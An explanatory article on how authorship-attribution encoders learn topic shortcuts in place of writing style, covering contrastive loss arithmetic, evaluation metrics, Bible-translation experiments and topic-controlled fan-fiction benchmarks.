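# Spurious correlations between author and topic in learned text representations

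## Authors, topics and the representations that models learn from text

Authorship analysis tries to determine who wrote a text from the text itself. Most current work trains a machine learning model on a large collection of writing by named authors, then applies it to texts whose authors are not named. This can go wrong because people tend to write about the same topics repeatedly. If one reviewer on a film site covers only action films, a model trained on the site can identify the reviewer from words such as "stunt", "explosion" and "chase" without learning anything about how the reviewer writes. Such a model would fail to match the reviewer to a lentil soup recipe they posted on a cooking forum under another name, and may well match them to a stranger who has described a car chase.

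Authorship attribution means deciding which of a set of candidate authors wrote a text, while authorship verification means deciding whether two texts have the same author. In *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift*, a survey last revised in 2026, Wang (2023) points out that the list of candidates is often incomplete, since an anonymous letter may come from someone nobody thought to include. Some attribution systems therefore allow the answer "none of these". Verification needs no list, so it suits cases where an investigator knows only some of the people who could have written the text.

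### From a text to a list of numbers

Many recent systems handle both tasks with an encoder, a neural network that turns a text into a representation. The representation is a list of numbers (a vector) of fixed length, which many papers call an embedding. Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2023), in *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?*, stress that the individual numbers have no meaning of their own. A representation is informative only through its distance from other representations. Contrastive training sets those distances by pulling together the representations of texts by the same author and pushing apart those of texts by different authors.

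The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. Multiply the two vectors number by number, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

An encoder with only two outputs can reproduce the reviewer's case. Suppose the first output rises with mentions of fights and chases, and the second rises with the use of semicolons. The encoder maps the reviewer's action review to (4, 3), a vector of length 5, and the reviewer's recipe, which has the same semicolons but no chases, to (0, 3). It maps a stranger's action review, which has no semicolons, to (4, 0). The cosine similarity between the reviewer's two texts is 9 / (5 × 3) = 0.6, and the similarity between the two action reviews is 16 / (5 × 4) = 0.8,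 so the reviewer's review is closer to the stranger's review than to the reviewer's own recipe. Real encoders have hundreds of outputs with no labels like "chases", so nobody can fix the problem by deleting the output for topic.

For verification, a system compares the similarity score with a cut-off. For attribution, it can rank the candidates by their similarity to the questioned text. *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (Man, Pham and colleagues, 2026) sets up the task this way.

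### Style and topic

Topic, or content, is what a text is about. Style is how someone writes it, meaning the choices of wording, grammar and punctuation that could differ while the meaning stays the same. Wang borrows an example from the literary scholar David Hoover, in which the same failed search is described in three ways. One writer might write "We were at a loss to find a suitable attendant for her", another "We could not find the right care-giver for her", and a third "Finding her a satisfactory attendant had us in a predicament." The idiom in the first version, the flat negative in the second and the odd grammatical subject in the third are matters of style. A person who keeps using the same pattern over years of writing leaves a trace that doesn't depend on topic.

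Even in this example, the choice between the two nouns is partly a choice about what to say, because a care-giver and an attendant are not exactly the same thing. Word choice carries both style and topic, and no rule sorts every word into one or the other. A common approximation treats content words (nouns, main verbs, adjectives, adverbs) as carrying topic and function words (articles, prepositions, pronouns, conjunctions) as carrying style. Wang and colleagues use this approximation but admit exceptions. For example, the adverb "happily" has content, but the adverb "instead" has a mostly grammatical function.

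The use of function words also varies with topic. Wang recounts a 2007 study by Mikros and Argiri of Modern Greek newspaper articles by two authors who both wrote about culture and politics. The frequencies of four of ten common function words changed significantly with topic. One author wrote longer sentences than the other on average about culture, but shorter ones about politics. Letter counts depend on topic too. Wang notes that if the available texts by a writer happen to be about theatre, the letter pair "th" will be too frequent in that writer's profile, and a classifier that relies on the profile will tend to attribute other people's texts about theatre, or about theory, to that writer.

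The same Greek study also gives some grounds for optimism, because much of what distinguished its two authors had little to do with their topics. When Mikros and Argiri kept only 22 topic-neutral measures, a classifier's accuracy at telling culture from politics fell from 79.5% to 49%, about chance level, while its accuracy at telling the two authors apart fell only from 96% to 93%. However, the study covered one pair of authors in one genre, and a test with thousands of candidate authors leaves far less room for error.

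*One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) lists the complete separation of style from content as an open problem. Wegmann, Aggazzotti and colleagues find in *A Survey on Representing Linguistic Style* that researchers disagree on what style is, and some linguists dispute that what looks like personal style belongs to the writer rather than to the situation. A workable definition of style is still the set of choices that leave the meaning unchanged. This test settles most cases, and those it leaves unsettled are mostly choices between near-synonyms.

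### Two routes from the author to the page

A small diagram shows why a model confuses the two:

- author → writing habits → words on the page
- author → favourite subjects → words on the page

During training, the model receives each text with its author's name and learns to infer the author from the words. Both the author's style and their usual topics affect the words, and the text doesn't mark which features come from which. Within the training collection, either is enough to identify the author. The difference matters only when the author writes about something new, because style carries over better than topic. For example, a film reviewer who writes a recipe still uses semicolons but no longer mentions car chases.

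Man and Nguyen (2024) drew a graph of this kind in which content and style are separate, independent causes of a text. They assumed that only style matters for authorship and that content varies freely from one author to the next. This is a sensible account of what a good model should respond to, but it is wrong about ordinary collections because authors return to recurring themes. *Leveraging Multilingual Training for Authorship Representation* (2025) traces the whole problem to this tendency. Man and Nguyen's assumptions leave out the arrow from the author to favourite subjects that produces the spurious correlation.

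A spurious correlation holds in the data at hand but not for the reason that matters, so it can break when circumstances change. On the film site, chase words and the reviewer's name really do occur together, but the correlation is spurious because it depends on the reviewer's choice of subject, which can change. A topic shortcut is a model's use of topic to predict an author, or some other label, which works only while the two keep occurring together. Contrastive training makes such shortcuts likely, since topic is often the easiest cue that separates one author's texts from another's.

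Models can learn to identify authors by their topics, which Man and colleagues call the content confounding problem. For example, a model might attribute a text to Arthur Conan Doyle because it is detective fiction. Such a model fails to recognize an author who changes subject and confuses authors who write about the same subject.

Training on a large and varied set of authors does not guarantee that a model learns style rather than topic. Wang and colleagues chose their training authors on the reasoning that only stable features help to recognise someone across many texts, but they concede that these features may not be stylistic. For example, a reviewer who only writes about action films has a topic as stable as any punctuation habit.

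### Scoring a model

The usual score for verification is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen same-author pair scores above a randomly chosen different-author pair. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to two action reviews by the same reviewer and 0.6 to that reviewer's action review and recipe. It gives 0.8 to two action reviews by different people, and 0.1 to an action review and somebody else's gardening post. The same-author score is higher in three of the four possible comparisons, so the AUC is 3/4 = 0.75. The model gets the fourth comparison wrong (0.6 against 0.8) because it treats a shared topic as evidence of a shared author.

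In search, a system ranks a pool of other texts by their similarity to a query text, and researchers mostly report mean reciprocal rank (MRR). A query's reciprocal rank is one divided by the position of the first text in the list that is by the query's author, and MRR is the average over all queries. If the first correct matches for three queries are at positions 1, 2 and 10, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3 ≈ 0.53.

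Recall@8 (R@8 or Success@8 in some papers) is the share of searches with a correct match among the first eight results. In the same example it is two out of three, or 0.67. The same change in ranking can move the two scores by very different amounts. If the third match moves from position 10 to position 8, Recall@8 rises to 1 while MRR rises only slightly, to 0.54.

Both search scores also depend on the size of the candidate pool. Wang cites a representation whose accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 46% as the number of candidates grew from two to 10,000. Scores from different tests are therefore a poor basis for ranking models.

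### When topic is fair evidence

Topic can be legitimate evidence of authorship. If a banned member of a general forum posted only about model railways, and a new account does the same, a moderator can reasonably treat this as some evidence that they are the same person. On a forum devoted to model railways, the shared topic would not be evidence. An investigator who compares a threatening letter with a suspect's work emails should expect the subjects to differ even if the suspect wrote both. The value of topic as evidence therefore depends on whether authors keep to their favourite subjects in the texts that the model will have to judge, and whether those subjects point to one author rather than to many. Sawatphol, Udomcharoenchaikit and Nutanong (2024), in *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification*, consider it unrealistic to assume that an author will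 always write on the same topics.

An earlier experiment shows how much performance can drop when the assumption fails. Sawatphol, Chaiwong and colleagues (2022), in *Topic-Regularized Authorship Representation Learning*, trained an encoder contrastively on Amazon reviews from four topics and tested it on authors who had not appeared in training. It reached a Recall@8 of 0.935 and an MRR of 0.873 on reviews from the same four topics, but only 0.699 and 0.560 on reviews from 18 other topics. A plain word count, with no neural network, did slightly better on the new topics (Recall@8 of 0.401) than on the old ones (0.343), so the second test was not simply harder. The encoder had learned something tied to its training topics, but the drop does not show how much of that was a shortcut and how much was real knowledge of how people write about those products.

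Wang cites a comparison that isolates the topic cue better, from a 2022 study of Reddit posts. A model trained without any control for topic reached an AUC of 0.79 when the different-author pairs could come from anywhere in the data. The AUC was 0.58, compared with 0.5 for guessing, when both texts in each of those pairs came from the same conversation, so the model could no longer rely on a difference in subject to tell the authors apart.

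Which model looks better can depend on the test. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026), a benchmark of 96 datasets for representations of style, compares several models, including LUAR, which was trained on Reddit with no constraint on topic, and CISR, whose training pairs were chosen to discourage reliance on content. In searches for texts by the same author, where author and topic may be correlated, LUAR reached an MRR of 0.776 and CISR 0.459. LUAR also led on the easiest verification sets, where topic still helps, with an AUC of 0.866 against 0.794. On the hardest sets, where topic doesn't help, CISR led with 0.656 against 0.612. That gap is small and both scores are too low for use in court, but anyone who used the search results to choose a model for texts on a single subject would have chosen the weaker one.

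Whether a model recognises authors by their style or by their topics matters to forensic examiners, scholars of disputed literary works, people who link accounts across websites, and people who test whether a machine wrote a text by comparing it with samples of a model's output. Author identification also affects people who want to stay anonymous. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 single texts, with no web access and no list of candidates. The model identified the writers of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference, and the accounts behind 31% of recent Reddit comments. Paraphrasing a text with an AI system gave its author only partial protection, because cues in the content survived the rewriting. Whether phrasing or a favourite subject reveals their identity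 makes little difference to people who want to stay anonymous.

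## How an encoder comes to rely on topic

People rarely train an authorship encoder from scratch. They start with a language model pretrained to predict missing words in a large body of general text, then fine-tune it on texts with known authors. Topic is easy to read from the vectors that pretraining produces, and using it lowers the training loss quickly during fine-tuning. The effect on the loss is easier to show because it only requires arithmetic.

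### One step of contrastive training

Fine-tuning works through the collection in small groups of texts, or batches. In each contrastive step the program picks one text as the anchor and a second text by the same author as the positive. In the usual arrangement, as Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, describe it, every other text in the batch then serves as a negative. A scoring rule, usually cosine similarity, gives one number for each comparison with the anchor. A loss called InfoNCE combines these numbers into a single measure of error:

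L = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(sᵢ⁻/τ) ) ]

Here s⁺ is the similarity between the anchor and the positive, sᵢ⁻ is the similarity between the anchor and the i-th negative, and Σ adds up the terms for all negatives. The temperature τ (tau) sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The loss is close to 0 when the positive is much more similar to the anchor than any negative is, and it grows as any negative becomes more similar to the anchor. After each batch, the program adjusts the encoder's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

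Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(s⁺/τ) gives a form that is easier to calculate with:

L = log( 1 + Σ exp((sᵢ⁻ − s⁺)/τ) )

Suppose the temperature is 0.1, the positive has a similarity of 0.9, and the batch contains a single negative. If the negative is about another topic and has a similarity of 0.1, the exponent is (0.1 − 0.9)/0.1 = −8, and the loss is about 0.0003. If the negative is about the same topic and has a similarity of 0.8, the exponent is −1 and the loss is about 0.31, more than 900 times as large.

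Training pushes each negative away with a strength proportional to its share of the sum in the denominator, as Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) derived in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, a study of image encoders. In a batch that contains both of the negatives above, the same-topic text therefore gets a push about 1,100 times as strong as the other one. At a temperature of 1, the push would be about twice as strong. A low temperature concentrates training on the hard negatives, if the batch has any.

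### What topic does to the loss

A random batch may have very few negatives on the same topic as the anchor text. Huertas-Tato, Girón-Jiménez and colleagues (2024), in *Isolating authorship from content with semantic embeddings and contrastive learning*, point out that the two texts in a positive pair, chosen because they share an author, often share a topic too, so the training also teaches the encoder to place same-topic texts close together.

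In a batch with 100 negatives, an encoder that hasn't yet learned anything useful gives all pairs about the same similarity, so the loss is log(101) ≈ 4.6. Suppose the collection has ten equally common topics and each author writes about one of them, so that about ten of the negatives share the anchor's topic. An encoder that has learned only topic might give a similarity of 0.9 to any text on the anchor's topic, whoever wrote it, and 0.1 to everything else. The loss is then log(1 + 10 + 0.03) ≈ 2.4, so learning topic alone removes almost half of it. The rest comes almost entirely from the ten same-topic negatives, and the encoder can reduce it further only by learning style.

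That remaining pressure mostly disappears when topics are narrower. With a thousand equally common topics instead of ten, about nine in ten batches contain no same-topic negative, and the topic-only encoder's loss on those batches is 0.03. Training then has almost nothing left to correct, even though the encoder cannot tell apart two people who write about the same topic. This is why some researchers draw negatives from the same conversation as the anchor.

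A low loss is therefore weak evidence of which features an encoder has learned. Robinson and colleagues proved that an encoder that ignores any given feature can reach the same minimum loss as one that represents it, in an idealised case where features vary independently and the number of negatives grows without limit. An earlier paper, *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* (2020), reports that training can also get stuck very near the minimum with features missing.

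Robinson and colleagues also tested this on artificial images that varied in colour, shape and texture. Across 33 encoders, those with lower loss tended to have vectors that predicted colour better but shape and texture worse. Colour was the easy feature, since it could be predicted even from the vectors of an encoder with random weights. When they made the negatives harder, by lowering the temperature or choosing more similar negatives, the encoders represented shape and texture better and colour worse. Topic is plausibly the easy feature in text, but the comparison is loose because colour and shape are separate properties of an image, while a single word can carry both topic and style.

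### Scoring the rule "same topic, same author"

Suppose a verification system has learned only to answer "same author" when two texts share a topic and "different authors" when they do not. There are again ten equally common topics and many authors, each of whom writes on one topic. Half of the test pairs have the same author.

- **Random pairs.** The rule is right on every same-author pair. Two different authors share a topic one time in ten, so it is right on 90% of the different-author pairs. Its accuracy is 95%.
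- **Different-author pairs that share a topic.** The rule is still right on every same-author pair but wrong on every different-author pair, so its accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.
- **Same-author pairs that also change topic.** Suppose the authors have moved on to new subjects since training, and the different-author pairs still share a topic. The rule is now wrong on every pair and scores 0%.

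The system is the same in all three tests. With k topics, its accuracy on random pairs is 1 − 1/(2k), so it would score 99% on a collection with fifty topics. The more finely subjects are divided among authors, the better a system that ignores style appears. A real encoder also picks up some style, so its accuracy would not fall all the way to 0%, but a high score on random pairs does not measure how much style it has picked up.

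### Why topic has a head start

So far the argument has assumed that an encoder finds topic before style. Pretraining is much of the reason it does. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, studied what happens when two features both predict the label during fine-tuning but only one is correct. They built 20 small datasets in which a model had to judge whether sentences were grammatical. In one, the correct feature was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the spurious feature was whether the sentence began with a particular word such as "often". They then added varying numbers of counterexamples, which were ungrammatical sentences that contained the spurious feature.

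Lovering and colleagues measured how easy each feature was to extract by calculating how many bits a classifier needs to encode the feature's value, given the pretrained model. The easier the correct feature was relative to the spurious one, the fewer counterexamples a model needed before it used the correct feature, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for the language model BERT and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the correct feature was much harder to extract, models often relied on the spurious one even though the correct one predicted every label. The researchers did not establish that ease of extraction causes this choice or test topic against an author's style. In authorship data, the counterexamples would be authors who write on several topics and authors who share a topic, and many collections have few of either.

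A similar contest appears in *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a write-up of work that used Redwood Research's automated research tools. The experimenters trained a small language model to separate Spanish code from English prose, then tested it on Spanish prose and English code. It sorted the new texts by language rather than by whether they were code. The experimenters repeated this with 663 pairs of 37 features and gave each feature a strength, much like a chess rating. The ratings predicted which feature the model would rely on in 92.4% of held-out pairs. Language and altered spelling, which run through a whole passage, were among the strongest features. Topic usually runs through a whole passage too, so it would probably rate highly, but the experimenters held topic constant between the classes in nearly all their pairs. The write-up puts the chance that its overall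 story is correct at about 80%.

More training data helps only under some conditions. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels as briefly as possible. The total length is that of the rule plus the corrections it needs. A learner moves from a simple shortcut to a more complex feature only when this saves more bits on corrections than the longer rule adds. For example, the topic rule above is wrong on 5% of random pairs, and recording its errors takes about 0.29 bits per pair. If a style rule is wrong on 1% of pairs, recording its errors takes about 0.08 bits per pair. If the style rule also takes 10,000 more bits to describe, it becomes the better choice after about 49,000 pairs. In the collection with fifty topics, however, the topic rule is also wrong on only 1% of pairs, so no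 amount of further data of the same kind would favour style.

Pretrained models do contain information about style. Kulumba and colleagues trained simple linear models to predict nine stylistic measures, such as word length, punctuation density and the frequency of function words, from the inner layers of several encoders. The linear models predicted these measures about equally well from every layer of every encoder, including one that had received no authorship training, but the encoders differed in how much they used this information. On a collection of scholarly papers in which the negatives came from the same field as the anchor, an encoder that averaged its word vectors before scoring found a correct match among the first 20 results in 12.1% of searches. An encoder with the same pretrained model, training data and loss that compared the two texts word by word did so in 48.5%. Averaging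 gives every word the same share of the correction, whether it is a comma or a technical term, so the encoder cannot strengthen the few words that distinguish an author.

### How far topic and style move a general-purpose embedding

Icard, Zve and colleagues (2025), in *Embedding Style Beyond Topics*, measured the balance between topic and style in encoders not trained on authorship. They took 73 texts from each of two French books. Raymond Queneau's *Exercices de style* tells the same story of a bus journey in many styles, and Félix Fénéon's *Nouvelles en trois lignes* reports all kinds of news in one terse, ironic style. Icard and colleagues then had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite Queneau's texts in Fénéon's style, and Fénéon's in Queneau's styles, to get all four combinations of one or many topics with one or many styles. They did this in both French and English.

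The researchers passed the texts through 12 embedding models, reduced each vector to two coordinates, and measured the average distance of each group's texts from the group's centre. They repeated the reduction 30 times because it involves chance. If topic matters more than style, Fénéon's originals (many topics, one style) should be more spread out than Queneau's (one topic, many styles). This was true for 9 of the 12 models in French and 11 of the 12 in English. The result is more striking because Queneau's styles differ far more from one another than those of ordinary authors do.

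Style also had an effect, since Fénéon's news items spread out further in all 12 models and both languages when GPT-4o rewrote them in many styles. The opposite test, rewriting Queneau's texts in a single style, gave less consistent results. It should have drawn the texts together, but in English six models showed a significant effect in the other direction. The study used 73 texts per group and measured distances after a drastic reduction to two dimensions, so it supports ranking topic above style but not estimating how much larger the effect of topic is.

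A follow-up, *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026), gives more weight to style. It used 13 embedding models and 96 excerpts each from Proust, Céline and Yourcenar. Each author's excerpts formed a tight group, which the study attributes to shared style because the topics within each group vary. This evidence is limited because each author's excerpts come from a single book, whose characters and setting could also explain the grouping. A cleaner test had three language models rewrite 96 versions of one bus-journey story in the style of each author. With the topic held fixed, the imitations of the three authors overlapped heavily, but those of Céline stayed partly separate. These embeddings therefore retain some stylistic information that topic cannot explain.

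Further training to match texts by meaning also seems to make stylistic information harder to use. Rivera Soto and colleagues gave 40 models overall scores out of 100 on tasks that depend on style. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, one of the leading models for matching texts by meaning, scored 34.7, and a similar model, E5-large-v2, scored 41.8. DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model with no extra training on meaning, scored 48.7, close to the 50.8 of the best model trained on authors. The exceptions in the study by Icard and colleagues fit this pattern, since the one English model in which topic did not dominate, xlm-roberta-large, also had no extra training on meaning.

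### A controlled experiment with Bible translations

In ordinary collections, nobody knows exactly how much a model could gain from content. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, avoided this problem by using English translations of the Bible, which give the same passage in several wordings. They cut each translation into passages of five verses and trained a classifier to identify each passage's translation. The translation stands in for style and the passage for content. They could vary how well content predicted the translation, from not at all to perfectly, by choosing which passages the classifier saw in which translation.

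They measured the overlap in content with a number called alpha:

α = 1 − I(C;S) / H(S)

C is the identity of the passage and S is the translation. H(S), the entropy of S, is the average number of bits needed to identify a text's translation, which is 1 bit for two equally common translations. I(C;S), the mutual information, is how much knowing the passage reduces that number. If every passage appears in only one translation, knowing the passage is enough to identify the translation, so I(C;S) equals H(S) and α is 0. If every passage appears in all the translations, knowing the passage doesn't help, so I(C;S) is 0 and α is 1.

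For a case in between, suppose there are ten passages from each of two translations, and four of the passages appear in both. Eight of the 20 texts come from shared passages, and for these, knowing the passage leaves the full 1 bit of uncertainty about which translation the text comes from. For the other 12, it leaves none. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.4 bits, so I(C;S) = 0.6 and α = 0.4. With any number of translations, α is the share of each translation's passages that the others also contain.

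Liu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, at six levels of overlap and tested each resulting model at all six. The table gives the percent accuracy for two translations, the American Standard Version and the Darby Bible, averaged over three runs. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Overlap in training | Test α = 0.0 | Test α = 0.2 | Test α = 0.4 | Test α = 0.6 | Test α = 0.8 | Test α = 1.0 |
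|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.0 | 94.9 | 82.2 | 63.8 | 56.2 | 55.1 | 55.3 |
| α = 0.2 | 88.5 | 94.7 | 81.5 | 67.0 | 64.6 | 65.4 |
| α = 0.4 | 84.2 | 89.9 | 91.5 | 82.8 | 74.4 | 75.5 |
| α = 0.6 | 84.8 | 86.2 | 88.9 | 89.5 | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| α = 0.8 | 85.6 | 86.0 | 85.3 | 85.9 | 87.8 | 86.7 |
| α = 1.0 | 87.4 | 88.3 | 88.6 | 88.0 | 85.9 | 86.7 |

The classifier trained without any shared content scored 94.9% on a test of the same kind but 55.3% on a test where content didn't help. The classifier trained on fully shared content scored 87.4% and 86.7% on the same two tests. Comparing them only on the first test, which resembles the usual practice of holding back part of a collection, would have favored the classifier that had learned almost nothing about style.

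On the test where content is useless (the last column), accuracy rose with each increase in training overlap up to α = 0.8, which did as well as full overlap. Even 20% shared passages raised accuracy from 55.3% to 65.4%.

Accuracy in the first row falls faster than it would if content had only stopped being helpful. At a test α of 0.4, 60% of the texts still come from passages that appear in only one translation. If content had indicated the correct translation for all of them, the classifier should have scored about 79% (0.6 × 94.9 + 0.4 × 55.3), but it scored 63.8%. Liu and colleagues assigned the unshared passages in sequence, so changing α probably also changed which parts of the Bible came from which translation. The content of some passages would then have indicated the wrong translation.

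No passage appeared in both the training and the test data, so the classifier cannot have reached 94.9% by memorising passages. It must have learned something broader, such as which books or subjects went with which translation. This is closer to how topic works in ordinary collections, where someone who reviews action films writes new reviews that are also about action films.

The pattern held with three, four and five translations. With five, a classifier trained without shared content scored 96.0% on the matching test and 52.1% when content no longer helped. One trained on fully shared content scored 81.2% and 79.2%, respectively. The first classifier had learned some style as well as the shortcut, since its 52.1% is well above the 20% expected from guessing.

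Liu and colleagues also checked how much content the classifiers kept internally. They froze each classifier, took the vector of 256 numbers from the layer just before its answer, and trained a small linear probe to match each passage in one translation to the same passage in another using only these vectors. The probe found the right passage more than 70% of the time when the classifier had trained without shared content, and less than 10% of the time when all content was shared. The rate fell steadily as more content was shared, and the trend was the same for two translations the classifiers had never seen.

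The probe's accuracy started high for all the classifiers, because pretrained RoBERTa already represents content well. After 20 of the 50 passes through the data, it was below 20% for the classifier with fully shared content and still above 80% for the one with no shared content. The second classifier, which relied on content, had therefore kept a feature that was there from the start and that the first had gradually lost. Where topic and author are related, losing topic also limits how much the vector can hold about the author.

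These classifiers learned from labels, and only the probe used contrastive training, so the experiment does not directly show what happens in a contrastive encoder. Theory suggests a similar effect there, though. Robinson and colleagues proved, in their idealised setting, that if the anchor, the positive and all the negatives share the same value of some feature, every encoder that minimises the loss discards that feature. Training pushes even harder against topic when the negatives share the anchor's topic and the positive is about something else, because an encoder that places same-topic texts close together then makes the anchor more similar to the negatives and less similar to the positive, which raises the loss.

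The experiment used one model and one kind of text, with Bible translations as an imperfect stand-in for authors. The measure α also treats passages as either identical or different, so two accounts of a battle count as no more alike than an account of a battle and a list of ancestors. Two people writing reviews or forum posts almost never write the same passage, so α would be 0 however much their subjects overlapped. To use α on such texts, a researcher has to match passages by a coarser topic label instead.

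## Measuring how much topic alone reveals about the author

Researchers can check any collection, even one where α is of no use, by running the intended test with a topic-only baseline, a model that receives the subject matter of each text and as little as possible of its style. If this baseline does well, another model's high score on the same test is weak evidence that it recognises style.

1. Fix the test, meaning the split into training and test texts, the pairs or searches, and the score. The baseline must face the same comparisons as the full model, because scores depend heavily on which different-author pairs the test contains.
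2. Reduce each text to its subject matter.
3. Train or prompt a model on the reduced texts, if possible a model of the same kind as the full one, so that any difference in score comes from the input.
4. Compare the baseline's score with guessing and with the full model's score.

In step 2, inputs that capture more of the topic also tend to capture more of the author's style. Metadata, such as the name of the forum where a post appeared, contains almost no style but is coarse. A few keywords per text are more specific, though somebody has to choose them. A topic model such as latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) finds groups of words that tend to occur together and describes each text as a mixture of them, for example 70% football and 30% travel. The classifier then receives only those proportions. Keeping all the content words preserves much more of the topic, but also stylistic choices such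 as "attendant" or "care-giver". It is therefore worth running at least one coarse input and one rich one.

Suppose the full model reaches an AUC of 0.85. If the baseline scores 0.55, the topic information it received explains little of that result. If the baseline scores 0.83, the full model may be doing little more than matching topics. The gap of 0.02 doesn't measure the contribution of style, because topic and style can both identify the same author. An author with a favourite subject and unusual punctuation is recognisable by either, so a model that received only style might also reach 0.83. Testing this requires removing the topic, for example by masking content words, as Zhu and Jurgens did in training.

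### What the labels give away

The simplest baseline uses only topic labels. PAN, a long-running series of shared tasks in text analysis, built its 2020 and 2021 authorship verification tasks from fan fiction, stories by fans about existing books, films and games. The topic label is the "fandom", such as Harry Potter or Star Wars. Kestemont, Manjavacas and colleagues (2021), in *Overview of the Cross-Domain Authorship Verification Task at PAN 2021*, report that the best system reached an AUC of 0.987 on 19,999 pairs of texts whose authors and fandoms were all absent from training.

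Brad, Manolache and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Authorship Verification Experimental Setups*, counted how often paired texts share a fandom in PAN's large training collection. Same-author pairs never do, while different-author pairs sometimes do. They then built five new splits of the collection. The training part of the hardest split has 124,000 same-author pairs, none within a fandom, and 124,001 different-author pairs, of which 62,286 are within a fandom. A rule that answers "different authors" when the two texts share a fandom and "same author" otherwise is right on 75% of these pairs without using the text. It is right on 62% of the test part, where fewer different-author pairs share a fandom. A shared topic here indicates different authors, the reverse of the usual correlation.

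Matching the labels across the two kinds of pair would remove this cue but not the influence of topic. In the 2021 test, the two texts in every pair come from different fandoms, but Wang notes that the PAN organisers still found same-author pairs to be closer in topic than different-author pairs. This is probably because a fandom fixes the characters and setting but not the kind of story, so someone who writes slow romances can write them for both Harry Potter and Twilight.

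### A content-word model on unseen fandoms

Sawatphol and colleagues (2024) built a richer baseline for the same fan fiction. Their TopicFit model replaces the most frequent words in the collection with asterisks, which removes most grammatical words. "The dogs and cats are running in the garden" becomes little more than "dogs", "cats", "running" and "garden". The model then counts the remaining words in each text, using a vocabulary taken from the training texts, and scores a pair of texts by the cosine similarity of their counts. The researchers expected TopicFit to fail on new topics.

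The experiment used 70 fandoms from a collection of about 4,000, split ten ways, each time testing on fandoms absent from training. TopicFit reached an AUC of 0.961, averaged over five random choices of the 70 fandoms. LUAR, trained on the same data with the full text, reached 0.964.

One explanation they give is topic leakage, where training and test texts have similar topics even though the split is supposed to separate them. To measure it, they averaged the vectors of each fandom's texts from SentenceBERT, an encoder trained to match sentences by meaning, and compared fandoms across the split. The similarity was 0.971 between "X-Men: Evolution" and "X-Men: The Movie", 0.961 between "Star Wars" and "Star Wars: The Clone Wars", and 0.951 between "Batman" and "DC Superheroes". Each pair shares largely the same characters under different labels.

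### Choosing topics that differ

Their remedy, Heterogeneity-Informed Topic Sampling (HITS), keeps only fandoms that are unlike one another. It starts with the fandom that has the lowest average similarity to all the others. It then gives each remaining fandom a leakage score:

leakage = mean(S) × max(S)

S is the set of similarities between the candidate and the fandoms already chosen. HITS adds the candidate with the lowest score, recalculates the scores, and repeats until it has the required number of fandoms.

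HITS includes the maximum similarity in its score to avoid selecting near-duplicates. Suppose it has chosen four fandoms. Candidate A has a similarity of 0.8 to each of them, and candidate B has a similarity of 0.95 to one and 0.7 to the other three. The mean alone would select B (0.76 against 0.80), although B nearly repeats a fandom already in the set. Multiplying the mean by the maximum gives 0.64 for A and 0.72 for B, so HITS selects A, which has the lower score.

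With 70 fandoms, HITS lowered the average similarity between training and test fandoms from 0.841 to 0.775. The most similar remaining pair, at 0.872, was "Girl Meets World" and "One Tree Hill", two television series about teenagers. The table compares five models on random and HITS fandoms. The character model counts short letter sequences, PPM measures how well one text helps to compress the other, and O2D2 is the neural system that won the 2021 PAN task. The overall score is the average of AUC and three other measures.

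| Model | AUC, random fandoms | AUC, HITS fandoms | Overall, random fandoms | Overall, HITS fandoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character sequences | 0.966 | 0.964 | 0.927 | 0.926 |
| PPM | 0.977 | 0.976 | 0.926 | 0.913 |
| LUAR | 0.964 | 0.964 | 0.889 | 0.887 |
| TopicFit | 0.961 | 0.950 | 0.874 | 0.852 |
| O2D2 | 0.901 | 0.904 | 0.671 | 0.648 |

TopicFit's scores on every measure and PPM's overall score fell by statistically significant amounts. The scores of the character model and LUAR barely changed. O2D2 probably scored low because the training sets were small, as its results varied widely from split to split.

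Rankings were also steadier with HITS. Sawatphol and colleagues compared the order of the five models across the ten splits using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical. The average was 0.92 for HITS and between 0.81 and 0.89 for the five random sets. On random fandoms, the character model and PPM were nearly tied, and the leader depended on the choice of fandoms. With HITS, the character model had an average rank of 1.2 and PPM 1.9. TopicFit came fourth in every HITS split, but on random fandoms it sometimes beat a full-text model other than O2D2.

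Stable rankings are useful, but they don't rule out reliance on topic, since a model that exploits topic in every split would also rank consistently. The comparison covers only five models, and the advantage depends on the number of fandoms and the topic representation. The correlation fell to 0.84 with 100 fandoms, and it was 0.65 with LDA in place of SentenceBERT.

More strikingly, TopicFit lost little on fandoms chosen to be dissimilar. Although it matches content words, it still reached an AUC of 0.950, so it misordered 5.0% of comparisons between a same-author and a different-author pair, against 3.6% for the character model. This may be partly because TopicFit compares two test texts directly instead of learning which subjects belong to which author. It therefore benefits whenever an author's two texts have similar content, however far both are from the training fandoms. These pairs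 may also be easier than PAN's own, since a simple distance-based baseline reached only 0.796 in the 2021 test.

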